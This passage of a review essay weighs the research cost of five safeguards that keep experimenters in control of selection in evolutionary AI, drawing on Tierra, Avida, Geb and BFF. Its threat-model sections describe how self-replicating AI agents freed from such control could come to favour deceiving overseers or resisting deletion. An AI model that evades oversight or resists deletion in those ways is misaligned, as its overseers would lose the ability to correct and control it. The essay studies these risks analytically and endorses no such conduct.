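# What it costs to keep experimenters in control of selection in evolutionary AI

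## The five safeguards and how their cost can be measured

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods for developing software by copying, changing and selecting programs. A computer holds a population of programs and copies some of them with small changes. Some of the copies become parents in the next round and others disappear. Artificial-life researchers use such populations to study evolution, while engineers use them to search for better programs. In recent engineering systems, a large language model often writes the changes. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that the model is then only the source of mutations, while a program or an AI agent's code is what reproduces.

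Experimenter control over selection means that the people running the process, not the evolving systems, decide which systems to copy, which to remove and by what rule. This control may make the process less inventive, since biological evolution, the most inventive process of this kind known, ran without it.

### The loop and its points of control

Evolution needs variation (members of a population differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents) and selection (some members leave more offspring than others). To make the points of control easier to find, evolution can also be divided into the three processes that every evolutionary system must carry out, according to Taylor (2018) in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*. Generation turns a stored description, such as a file of code, into behaviour. Evaluation determines which individuals reproduce, how often, with which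 partners, and how long each one lives. Reproduction with variation produces the offspring's altered description.

Each process can be extrinsic, carried out by a special-purpose mechanism outside the population, or intrinsic, carried out by the evolving system's own parts. For example, a bacterium copies itself, whereas a typical engineering program is copied by a controller.

In simplified notation, Taylor writes evaluation as

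(l, s, m) = E(p, a, b)

where p is an individual's behaviour, a its physical surroundings and b the other individuals around it. The outputs are a lifetime l, a reproduction schedule s and a set of mates m. An experimenter can therefore hold evaluation by writing the function E, or can leave E alone and restrict a and b. The five safeguards do some of each:

- Centralized copying holds reproduction. Only a process that the experimenter runs can create new copies or variants.
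- Explicit culling holds the lifetime l. The experimenter's rule decides which systems to remove, and when.
- A capped resource pool holds part of the surroundings a. It is a fixed limit on the computing time, memory, money or materials that the whole population can use.
- Frozen reproduction code prevents the evolving systems from changing the code that makes offspring, or the code that chooses parents. These are separate pieces of software, and an experimenter can freeze one without the other.
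- A sandbox holds the outer boundary of a and b. It is an isolated computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), shows why it matters which code is frozen. Its coding agents rewrite their own code. They cannot change how the archive of earlier variants is maintained, or parent selection, the rule that decides which archived variant to copy and change next.

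### One hundred programs, with the safeguards and without

In a simple example with all five safeguards in place, 100 small programs meant to sort lists of numbers run on a machine with no network connection. A controller runs each program for at most one second on some test lists and scores it for correctness. It then deletes the 50 lowest scorers, copies each of the other 50 once, and changes a random line in every copy. The programs cannot edit the controller. After 200 rounds, the controller has made 10,000 new programs, the population is still 100, and the scoring has taken at most 20,000 seconds of processor time, about five and a half hours. If a mutation produced the beginnings of a self-copying routine, that routine would not increase the program's number of descendants.

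The experimenter's rule governs the run, but the run can still go wrong if the rule is bad. For example, if the test lists are the same in every round, a program that merely stores the right answers will score as well as one that sorts.

With all five safeguards removed, each program carries a routine that copies its own code into free memory, with an occasional error. The machine is on the internet, and nobody scores or deletes anything. Suppose that 99 of the programs take ten minutes to copy themselves and that one, because of an error, takes five. After about 66 minutes, the fast copier has about 9,800 descendants, as many as the other 99 programs have combined. After 100 minutes, the fast copier's descendants make up 91% of the population. Sorting will probably vanish, because nothing in this run rewards it and a program that loses its sorting routine has less code to copy and so copies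 faster. Once memory fills up, the advantage passes to programs that overwrite their neighbours or reach other machines.

The run with the controller uses explicit selection, in which the experimenter writes the score or rule. The rule need not name a goal. Taylor counts algorithms that reward novelty as having an extrinsic evaluation, because someone had to write down how to calculate novelty. The free-running population uses endogenous selection, which arises because some systems survive and copy themselves more than others, without a designer setting a score. For AI, *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, uses the term "breeder scenario" when people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem scenario" when selection arises in an open environment. How close present AI is to the ecosystem scenario became disputed in 2026.

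Many real systems fall between these descriptions, and the safeguards do not work independently. A memory cap alone, for example, gives an experimenter little control over selection, because it makes memory scarce, so the programs compete for it and endogenous selection gets stronger. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the breeder and ecosystem labels will be hard to use in governance without measurable thresholds. Asking which of the five safeguards a system has is at least more specific than asking which label fits it.

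### Why anyone wants the safeguards

When systems control their own copying, any trait that helps them copy themselves becomes more common, whether or not people want it. In the sorting example, the loss is trivial. If the systems were capable AI agents instead of sorting programs, the traits that spread could include deceiving the people in charge or resisting deletion.

Much of the present concern goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). The paper starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and different variants propagate at different rates. Hendrycks holds that AI development will meet all three, since many different agents will exist, developers will base new ones on old ones, and the more successful designs will spread. Literal copying isn't necessary, because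 imitating a rival's design also produces resemblance. Competition between companies and between states then determines which agents spread. An agent told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better, and others will adopt it. Hendrycks expects the most influential agents to end up selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they consciously intend it.

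Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding also meets them, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because people kill aggressive dogs or keep them from reproducing. They think selection by foresighted people resembles domestication, for which the usual test is whether humans control reproduction. Current AI passes that test because people decide which systems to develop and release. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees, arguing that selection for usefulness tends to make AI submissive, even sycophantic.

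Boudry and Friederich seem right that Lewontin's conditions alone do not produce selfishness. But they also warn that a domesticated system need not be safe, since a military could select for lethality, and they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without supervision and competed for resources would be very dangerous.

Unwanted traits can also spread when no agent is scheming. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents built on language models answered arithmetic problems for a simple market. Each run began with 20 agents whose standing instructions were mutated copies of one prompt. The populations developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. The experimenters designed the setting to demonstrate selection on correlated traits, so the result shows that this can happen but gives little idea of how often it would.

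Hendrycks and the two philosophers agree about what happens if people lose control of reproduction, although they disagree about where market competition leads while people remain the selectors. Their agreement is a reason to keep the safeguards, but it has to be weighed against what the safeguards cost.

### Three kinds of cost

Lower capability on a set task is the easiest cost to measure. Experimenters give the same task and budget to two versions of a system, one with the safeguard and one without, and the cost is the difference in final score.

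A safeguard can also reduce open-endedness, a system's capacity to keep producing new and increasingly complex or interesting things. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts a formal definition that requires a system to be both novel and learnable. A system is novel if, after an observer has watched it up to some moment and stopped learning, every later output is eventually followed by one that the observer would predict less well. It is learnable if an observer who had watched for longer would predict those later outputs better. Television static is not open-ended, because watching it for longer doesn't help anyone predict what comes next.

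There is no agreed way to measure this. Packard, Bedau and colleagues concede in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) that the word "interesting" makes their leading category of open-ended evolution vague and subjective. They need a word like this because one very simple model keeps generating new entities that are statistically almost all alike.

Taylor gives a theoretical reason to expect a cost here. If individuals do not interact and the rules for evaluation and reproduction never change, the population climbs to a local optimum, a design that no available mutation can improve, and stays there. Letting individuals alter their own reproduction may free them from that optimum, since new kinds of mutation bring new designs within reach. Evolution still stops once every individual has reached the best score that the fixed evaluation allows. It can continue only if the evaluation changes,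 which can happen when the surroundings change or when rivals evolve too. On this reasoning, fixing the reproduction code makes a population more likely to get stuck early, and fixing the evaluation limits how far it can improve.

Taylor's argument covers only the exploration of a fixed space of possibilities. For larger kinds of novelty, Taylor suggests richer environments, such as one where the evolving programs can use resources from the internet, but a strict sandbox would prevent this.

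*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) illustrates the tension between control and discovery by comparing a society of free and open research with one in which a central agency directs the scientists. The directed society would probably discover less, but the free one might publish something very dangerous. The paper leaves open how far anyone can constrain an open-ended search and still get its benefits. Sheth and colleagues go further and assert that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily degrades the third. They offer an argument and an illustration but no controlled experiment, so the claim is better read as a hypothesis.

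The remaining kind of cost is running cost, which is the money, time or human labour a safeguard uses. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a program-search system, needed about a million iterations to find a new rule for bin packing, the problem of fitting objects into as few containers as possible. A safeguard that added one cent of automatic checking to each iteration would add $10,000. If a person had to spend one minute on each candidate, the checking would take nearly 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. A resource cap lowers the running cost instead, because it limits spending on a run.

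### What an ablation can show

The best evidence of cost is an ablation, an experiment that removes or freezes one component to measure what it contributed. Neuroscientists used the same idea earlier, learning what brain regions do by observing the effects of damage to them, as *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) recounts. In AI research an ablation may also alter the component, as *AblationBench* (2025) notes in its instructions for planning such studies. To measure the cost of a safeguard, experimenters run the same system repeatedly with and without the safeguard and change nothing else. Comparing two different systems gives much weaker evidence. If an agent in a sandbox scores lower than a rival outside one, the rival may simply have a better language model.

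*Hyperagents* (2026) tests a system whose meta agent, the part that writes changes to agents, can itself change during a run. In one baseline, the researchers kept the initial meta agent fixed throughout. Comparing this baseline with the full system gives an estimate of how much performance is lost on their tasks when the meta agent is frozen. In a separate baseline, they removed the archive.

Few cases allow such a clean comparison. Often the researchers built the safeguard in from the start and never ran the system without it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps parent selection fixed, and its developers left changing it to future work. Removing a safeguard can also change several things at once. If programs can copy themselves freely with no cap, the population grows and the two runs no longer use equal resources. A population under endogenous selection may also have no task score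 to compare.

Chance is another difficulty. Sheth and colleagues point out that small differences at the start of an open-ended run can cascade, making outcomes hard to reproduce or trace to a cause. The remedy is to repeat the run many times, which is expensive when every step calls a large language model.

Experiments with small digital organisms can be repeated many times, and one shows that a safeguard's cost can be negative. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, used Avida, a platform in which self-copying programs compete and mutate. They were studying mutation rates, not safety, but fixing the mutation rate freezes one part of how offspring are produced. They tried 15 fixed rates, with 50 runs of roughly 15,000 generations at each. Populations held at the best rate, about 4.6 mutations per genome per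 generation, reached an average log fitness of 14.45. When the rate could evolve, average log fitness reached only 4.61 from a high starting rate and 1.23 from a low one.

Selection had favored short-term success over long-term improvement. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so a lineage that mutates less does better at first, even if it gives up later improvements. In direct contests, organisms that never mutated drove those with the best long-term mutation rate extinct in all 50 trials, each time within 40 generations.

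The advantage of a fixed rate depended on the problem. Clune and colleagues also built simple test problems in which improvement never required passing through a wide stretch of worse designs. On these problems, evolving rates did slightly better than the best fixed rate. Even where a fixed rate did better, the researchers had found that rate by trial, in a search that took 750 runs.

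## Tierra and later simulated worlds with no designer-set fitness

Thomas Ray, a biologist then at the University of Delaware, argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that artificial selection, in which the simulator copies organisms and selects them by a written rule, "can never be as creative as natural selection". Organisms under artificial selection cannot develop their own fitness functions, the rules that link what an organism does to how many descendants it leaves. Ray built a world called Tierra to remove that limit, and several later worlds provide evidence on whether removing it helps.

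### How Tierra works

Tierra is a virtual computer, software that imitates a machine nobody has built. In most of Ray's runs, its memory held 60,000 instructions. Each organism is a short program in that memory with its own virtual processor.

Ray wrote the first organism by hand. This ancestor has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself. It searches memory for the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of that length from Tierra's operating system. It then copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time, and executes a "divide" instruction that gives the copy its own processor. The first replication takes 839 steps.

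Tierra supplies the variation by flipping a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions executed and by making a copying error about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At those rates, roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor contains a copying error.

If no programs were deleted, their copies would fill the memory and the system would lock up. Ray therefore added a "reaper", which starts deleting programs when memory is about 80% full. A new program joins the bottom of a queue, and the reaper deletes whichever program is at the top. A program can move up one place when it executes an instruction that causes an error, and down one place when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions. The reaper therefore tends to delete old and faulty programs first.

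In Tierra, Ray gave up both explicit selection by a score and centralized copying. Each organism has its own copying routine, which mutates along with the rest of its code, and Tierra has no code for choosing parents. Ray kept the sandbox, the memory cap and a culling rule, but the rule does not depend on whether a program is useful for anything.

Ray also kept a less obvious control, the rule for sharing out processor time. An experimenter can use such a rule to steer evolution a long way without writing a fitness score. If every program gets equal time, short programs have the advantage because they have less to copy. If time is proportional to length, selection favors neither short nor long programs, and if it grows faster than length, selection favors long ones. In one run under the last setting, programs grew past 23,000 instructions.

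### What evolved in Tierra, and where it levelled off

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray traced one kind to a single flipped bit in the ancestor's instruction 42, which turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant calculated its length as 45 instead of 80 and copied only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring had no copying routine. But Tierra protects a program's memory only against writing, not against reading or execution, so the short program could reproduce by running a neighbor's copying routine.

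Other organisms then evolved in response, although nobody had written a score that rewarded them for it. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite got past the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" of 80 instructions captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. The programs that evolved next had 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to similar programs. Cheaters of 27 instructions then slipped in between them and seized control.

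The parasites also helped keep the population varied. Ray switched mutation off and started a community with 20 sizes of self-copying program. Only the eight smallest sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one type of parasite in a second run of similar length, 16 sizes remained, counting the parasite.

The organisms also became much more efficient. In *Evolutionary Optimization*, Ray reports that the shortest program able to copy itself unaided had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles, against 839 for the ancestor, which makes it 5.75 times as efficient. But in each run the programs shrank to some minimum size and stayed there however long Ray let the run continue, and in some runs that minimum was 27 or 30 instructions instead of 22. They had apparently reached the kind of local optimum that Taylor's argument predicts.

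Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, used the size-neutral setting. The populations stayed near the ancestor's length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then shifted within one or two million instructions to programs about 400 to 800 instructions long. The most common sizes kept changing after that, but Ray had not seen a population move on to a substantially different range. Two communities died out after their programs grew about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. Ray suspected that hardly any program could still copy itself accurately. The fixed mutation rate, which had helped Clune and colleagues' populations in Avida, probably killed these two communities.

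Ray described these results as open-ended evolution, which seems too generous for a process that kept reaching plateaus. An experimenter could also have selected for efficiency explicitly, by counting processor cycles and keeping the programs that used the fewest. The succession of parasites and defenses is better evidence for Ray's view, because an engineer designing a fitness score would have had little reason to reward it.

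### What the virtual machine cost

Ray gave three reasons for keeping the organisms inside a virtual computer. The most urgent was that evolving machine code might turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. Inside the simulator, the programs were only data to the real computer. Another reason was that organisms written for a real machine would become obsolete along with it.

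Ray thought the remaining reason might make the other two irrelevant. Real machine languages are so brittle that almost any random change to a working program breaks it, so evolution in them might make little progress. Ray compared Tierra with Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a computer's memory. Some versions of the game's language have about 100 billion possible instructions, counting the numbers attached to the ten basic ones. Tierra's language has 32 instructions and no attached numbers. Its programs also find pieces of code by matching short patterns instead of by exact address, much as molecules find each other by shape.

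Coreworld, an earlier simulation, supports Ray's worry about brittleness. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports that self-copiers of just two instructions often took over Coreworld. When its developers added a working, more complex self-copier, its own copying errors eventually drove it extinct.

The sandbox did not limit what Tierra's organisms could do, because they could not have run anywhere else, and the simulator let Ray design a language in which they could evolve. Real machine code may be better suited to evolution than Ray feared, since Agüera y Arcas and colleagues later saw self-copying programs arise in the instruction set of the Zilog Z80, a commercial processor. But they ran the programs in an emulator, so those programs were sandboxed too.

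The main drawback of running the organisms in a simulator was that they ran slowly. Ray's laptop had a 20-megahertz processor and executed about 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, or one for every 6,000 clock cycles. Ordinary code on that chip needed a few cycles per instruction, so the simulator slowed the organisms roughly a thousandfold. Hardware is now fast enough that this slowdown matters little. One of the setups in *Computational Life* executes about 3 billion simulated instructions a second, enough to complete the equivalent of Ray's longest run in about one second.

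A sealed world can also give its organisms little to adapt to. Tierra's memory was uniform and its processor time arrived evenly, so the organisms had to adapt mainly to one another. Ray's later version, Network Tierra, ran on many connected computers. Programs could migrate between machines and collect data on conditions elsewhere to help them find spare processor time. In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray explained the aim by comparison with life on Earth, where the richest evolution seems to have come with the change from single-celled to many-celled life. He regarded programs that run several threads of instructions at once as a digital counterpart of many-celled life.

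The seed organism in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) grew to ten such "cells", two for reproduction and eight for sensing. The network gave the organisms something to sense and a use for specialized parts. However, Ray and Hart designed the division of labor into the seed, so it does not show that a wider environment produces complexity. The experiment was also not a clean test of removing the sandbox, because the organism and its surroundings had both changed. Ray had enlarged the sandbox, but the programs still ran only on Tierra's virtual machines.

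### Activity statistics and the world that passed

At first, researchers judged by impression whether a world like Tierra was open-ended. During the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed a set of measurements, called evolutionary activity statistics, to test whether evolution keeps producing new things and keeps using them.

An experimenter first chooses a type of component to track, such as genes. The activity of component i at time t, written aᵢ(t), is the number of time steps for which it has existed so far, and it falls to zero if the component disappears. The total activity is

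A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t)

and the diversity D(t) is the number of components present. Suppose that one gene has lasted 1,000 steps, another has lasted 300, and a third died out after 10. Total activity is then 1,300, diversity is 2 and mean activity is 650.

To measure novelty, the experimenter picks a band of activity values high enough that a component is unlikely to have lasted that long by luck, but low enough that the component still counts as recent. "New activity" is the sum of the activity values in this band, divided by D(t).

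The experimenter sets the band using a "shadow" run. Each birth or death in the real run is matched by one in the shadow run, but there the organisms that reproduce or die are chosen at random, so whatever persists does so by chance. A system counts as having unbounded evolution if its total activity grows without limit while new activity stays above zero. Researchers applied the test to several artificial worlds, including some modeled on Tierra, but for some years only the fossil record passed.

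Channon (2001), in *Passing the ALife test*, reported the first artificial world to pass the test on its own. This world, Geb, holds at most 400 agents, one per square of a 20 by 20 grid. Each agent is controlled by a neural network that grows as its genes specify. An agent can turn, move forward, kill the agent in front of it or reproduce with that agent. Geb has no score, and all selection comes from what the agents do to each other. In a typical run of 6 million time steps, with more than 580 million births, total activity kept rising and new activity stayed positive.

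Seventeen of the 20 runs looked like this. Of the other three, two effectively died out, even though Channon had set a minimum population of 20. In the third, a mutation spread that made agents try to kill constantly and never reproduce. Channon blamed the small population for all three.

Channon was also the first to criticize the result. The shadow population drifts away from the real one, so it eventually stops being a fair comparison. Mean activity is also a poor measure, because when diversity is bounded, a single gene that survives forever makes it grow without limit. Median activity, corrected against the shadow, appeared to level off. Channon's longer paper, *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, introduced a correction that compares real and shadow activity component by component, and reported that Geb still passed.

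Packard and colleagues note that activity statistics can track only the kinds of component that someone specified in advance, so they may miss a new kind. They also report that the complexity of Geb's most complex individuals grows only with the logarithm of the limits on world size and network size, so each doubling of both limits adds about the same amount. Geb's resource caps do therefore hold complexity down, but as they are relaxed, each further gain in complexity takes more computing than the last.

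The test also provides only limited evidence about what is lost by using safeguards, because a shadow run replaces endogenous selection with chance rather than with a score written by an experimenter. Passing shows that selection among Geb's agents does more than chance would, but not whether explicit selection could do as well.

Stout and Spector, whose work Channon describes, came closest to making that comparison. They tried to make obviously unlifelike systems pass the test, and failed. With simple fitness functions, innovation and persistence seemed to trade off. They concluded that a successful function would have to keep changing so that innovation is always necessary, while also keeping earlier innovations useful. This is some evidence in Ray's favor, although it covers only simple functions.

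Leaving out the score is not enough by itself to produce open-ended evolution. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (De Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) examines a world whose agents eat one another, clone themselves when they have enough energy, and inherit traits such as speed and maximum lifespan. Each of the 20 runs lasted 2 million steps. Total activity appeared unbounded in eight of them. None passed the stricter version of the test, which periodically resets the shadow population to match the real one, and new activity was zero most of the time. De Pinho and Sinapayen classified the curves by eye and tracked only genes, so the world might do better if they tracked species. Still, they could name only a few programs, including Geb, that have shown signs of open-endedness.

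### Self-copiers from random code

Ray started with an organism that could already reproduce, whereas the *Computational Life* experiments start with random bytes. Their main version has 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long, in a simple programming language called BFF. The simulator repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result for a limited number of steps and separates them again. BFF programs can write to the joined string as they run, so one program can overwrite its partner. There is no score, and the simulator never adds or deletes a program.

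Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, and about as often with random mutation switched off. In runs of only 128 rounds, this happened 3 times in 1,000, so the self-copiers were not usually there from the start. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

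The result depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write took 60 bytes, and a variant of the language allowed a 25-byte one. Either would often take over when inserted into the population, but no self-copier arose from random code in billions of executions.

An overlapping team has since revised the explanation. The 2024 experiments could detect a self-copier only after it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that tests programs one at a time. It runs each candidate through a chain of five copies, next to random partners, and counts how many of its 64 bytes are preserved. This let them compare the BFF population with a process that generates and tests random strings, in which programs never interact.

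| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| BFF programs interacting | 5 million |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, half the bytes valid instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction did about six times better than naive guessing, but much worse than guessing with a slightly better mix of bytes. It did, however, allow self-copiers to spread. Knierim and colleagues also ran BFF while cancelling any interaction that built up copied pieces beyond a set level of complexity, and self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

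This is an unusually direct comparison between a free-running population and a procedure that an experimenter controls from start to finish. The controlled procedure found the target sooner, but the target was simple and the researchers used their knowledge of it to choose the bytes. Knierim and colleagues still think that recombination, the mixing of genetic material, is powerful in biology, but they no longer regard BFF as an effective model of it.

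The BFF programs started without a copying routine, but their ability to write into each other's memory was enough for one to arise. An experimenter who wants to be the only source of copies therefore has to control write access as well as leave out the copy command.

Self-copying does not always lead to further evolution. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Walter Fontana in which small mathematical functions acted on one another. The whole population often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives and so reproduces itself when applied to itself. Selection within the simulation favored this simplest way to persist, and some experiments had to forbid the identity function to get anything more interesting.

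### Neural networks that evolve without resets or rewards

Neuroevolution develops neural networks by mutating and selecting them instead of training them. It normally runs in episodes, in which the agents act for a while, the experimenter scores them, the best become parents, and the world resets. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) removed both the scores and the resets in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*.

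Their world is a grid of 200 by 400 cells in which food grows back faster where more food is nearby. Thousands of agents can live there. An agent reproduces if it keeps its energy above a threshold for long enough, and it dies if its energy falls too low. A run lasts a million time steps, which takes about 20 minutes.

Two foraging strategies evolved and coexisted in the run the researchers analyzed most closely. Some agents traveled in nearly straight lines and ate what they came across, while others stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread. The researchers then tested 50 evolved agents, each alone, in small worlds with different amounts of food. Nine ate less readily when food was plentiful, leaving a stock that would keep growing. When other agents could appear and compete, consumption rose at first and later slowed again.

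Hamon and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in a similar world, where agents reproduced according to a fitness score and a single strategy took over. The difference suggests that selection without a fitness score can preserve variety that a score would eliminate. But the earlier agents also had simpler networks, so the score may not explain the difference.

Giving up control of the population also made the experiment unreliable. Even after some tuning, the population collapsed in three of the five runs. In an episodic system, the experimenter would have restored the population at the start of the next round.

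### Which safeguards these worlds dropped

All of these worlds kept the sandbox and limited space, population or food. They differ in what makes the copies and what removes the losers.

| World | What makes a copy | What removes an organism | Can the code that makes offspring evolve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The organism's own routine | The reaper, by age and errors | Yes |
| Geb | The simulator, when an agent's network triggers it | Other agents, by killing it or by placing a child on its square | No |
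| BFF | One program writing over another | The same overwriting | Yes |
| De Pinho and Sinapayen's world | The simulator, when an agent has enough energy | Predators, lack of energy or an inherited age limit | No |
| Hamon and colleagues' world | The simulator, when an agent has kept its energy up | Lack of energy | No |

Geb has the strongest evidence of open-endedness, though its reproduction code does not evolve. Its agents determine when to reproduce and with whom, but the simulator combines and mutates the parents' genes by a fixed method. Tierra and BFF let the copying code itself evolve, and neither has comparable evidence of open-endedness. The worlds differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle whether evolvable copying code helps, a question that researchers on self-reproducing programs have studied more directly. But it does suggest that a designer can drop explicit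 selection and get most of the benefit while still controlling how offspring are made.

Tierra's memory cap and its culling rule, the reaper, worked together. Without the reaper, evolution would have stopped as soon as the memory filled, so culling was a net benefit. The experimenters also had no need to remove the sandbox, because everything the organisms used was inside it. That will not be true for AI agents whose work depends on the internet or on paying customers.

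Explicit selection may not rule out open-endedness. Packard and colleagues discuss Hash Chemistry, a model by Hiroki Sayama with a fitness function fixed in advance. The function can score groups of neighboring entities as well as single ones, so the range of things available to evolution grows as larger groups form. Because of that growth, Taylor's argument about fixed evaluations doesn't apply to Hash Chemistry.

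None of these worlds produced a skill that seems out of reach for explicit selection. Faster copying is easy to score, a random-number generator and a detector were enough to find self-copiers, and foraging is a standard task in ordinary neuroevolution. Ray's organisms also developed relationships that nobody had asked for, and such variety is the strongest argument for leaving selection to the population. But Ray acknowledged a drawback in 1991, quoting the theorist Peter Cariani's point that devices that set their own criteria "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes", because those criteria might diverge from ours.

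## Avida: designer-set rewards, limited resources and culling

In Avida, the platform that Clune and colleagues used to study mutation rates, programs copy themselves as they do in Tierra, but the experimenter can also reward them for computing any of a chosen list of logic functions. The reward is extra processing time, which lets a program copy itself sooner. Avida is therefore a mixed case, in which the organisms do the copying but the experimenter influences which of them copy fastest. According to *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, it is the most widely used platform for research on self-copying programs. Researchers have therefore been able to vary the rewards, the resources and the culling rule separately, often with 50 or more repeated runs.

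### How the rewards work

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes the best-known Avida experiment. Each organism's genome is a loop of instructions, drawn from a set of 26, that its virtual processor executes. The ancestor has 50 instructions, of which 15 copy the genome and 35 do nothing. Copying errors occur at a fixed rate and give the ancestor's offspring an average of 0.225 mutations each.

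The organisms live on a grid of 3,600 cells. A newborn goes at random into its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, and the previous occupant dies. Death therefore doesn't depend on how well an organism performs, and the population never grows.

In each unit of time, Avida executes an average of 30 instructions per organism. An organism's share depends on its genome length and on its "merit", which starts at 1 and goes up by a set factor for each function the organism performs. Its fitness, or expected rate of reproduction, is

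w = L × M / C

where L is the genome length, M is the merit and C is the number of instructions it must execute to produce one offspring. Including L means that short programs have no automatic advantage, as in Ray's size-neutral setting. Lineages can raise w by copying more efficiently, which lowers C, or by earning rewards, which raises M.

The functions take one or two strings of 32 bits and output another. The only logic instruction is "nand", which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else, so organisms have to build every other function out of nands. Performing a function multiplies an organism's speed by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nands that can compute it. The two simplest functions double the speed. The hardest, EQU, needs five nands and multiplies it by 32. EQU outputs 1 wherever its two inputs agree and 0 wherever they differ, so for 1100 and 1010 it outputs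 1001. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write has 19 instructions.

With these rewards, an organism that performed all nine functions would run about 33.5 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none. The reward table thus has much of the effect of a fitness score, even though the organisms copy themselves and nobody ranks them or picks parents.

### Same organisms, different reward tables

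Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations with all nine functions rewarded, for about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's replication rate, and EQU evolved in 23 of them. They then ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. It evolved in none of these, even though they tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each against 12.2 million in the first set.

The researchers also tried 36 tables that left out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once under every table. So it was enough to reward most of the simpler functions, and the designer did not have to know the right path to EQU.

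One population's history helps explain why. EQU first appeared there after 111 mutational steps, in an organism with 60 instructions. The organism lost EQU if any one of 35 instructions was disabled, and 22 of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions. If the simpler functions had not been rewarded, selection would not have favored keeping those 22 instructions.

The experimenters had the same amount of control in both sets of 50 runs. In both, the organisms copied themselves, their copying code could mutate, and deaths were random. Only the reward table differed, and the success rate fell from 46% to zero, so self-copying did not make up for a badly designed reward. Lenski and colleagues did not run a version with centralized copying, which means we can't tell from their experiment whether self-copying helped at all. But the results do show that rewarding the wrong things can do far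 more harm than many people would guess from the debate about control.

"The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features" anticipates the complaint that the researchers "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that organisms could build from other useful ones. It replies that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good answer for a biologist but less helpful to an engineer, who may not know which simpler skills lead to the one that matters.

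### Parasites instead of graded rewards

Selection among the organisms can sometimes supply the missing steps. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed the graded rewards from Avida. Organisms needed a single resource, which they could obtain by performing any of the nine functions, with no bonus for the harder ones. In half of the runs, the researchers added parasites. A parasite could infect a host if both performed at least one of the same functions, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

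EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations that coevolved with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. A host could escape infection by switching to a different function. But parasites tended to keep the ability to attack through functions that hosts had used earlier, so the safe functions were increasingly the difficult ones.

This is a point in favor of endogenous selection, although these runs were five times as long as those of Lenski and colleagues and had room for four times as many organisms. The researchers also wrote the infection rule, which tied survival to the same nine functions, so they still chose the functions even though they did not rank them.

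In another treatment, Zaman and colleagues controlled the parasites' reproduction. Whenever a parasite reproduced, the software gave the offspring a genome from a fixed list, saved halfway through an earlier run, instead of its parent's genome. Hosts facing these parasites became more complex than hosts without parasites, but significantly less complex than hosts whose parasites could evolve. Hosts were also less complex than those with evolving parasites when the researchers replayed the changes recorded in an earlier parasite population.

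Here, controlling reproduction did reduce the complexity that evolved, but probably because it stopped the parasites from evolving rather than because the software made the copies. A controller that copied the successful parasites, with mutations, could have let them keep adapting to the hosts.

### Limits on separate resources

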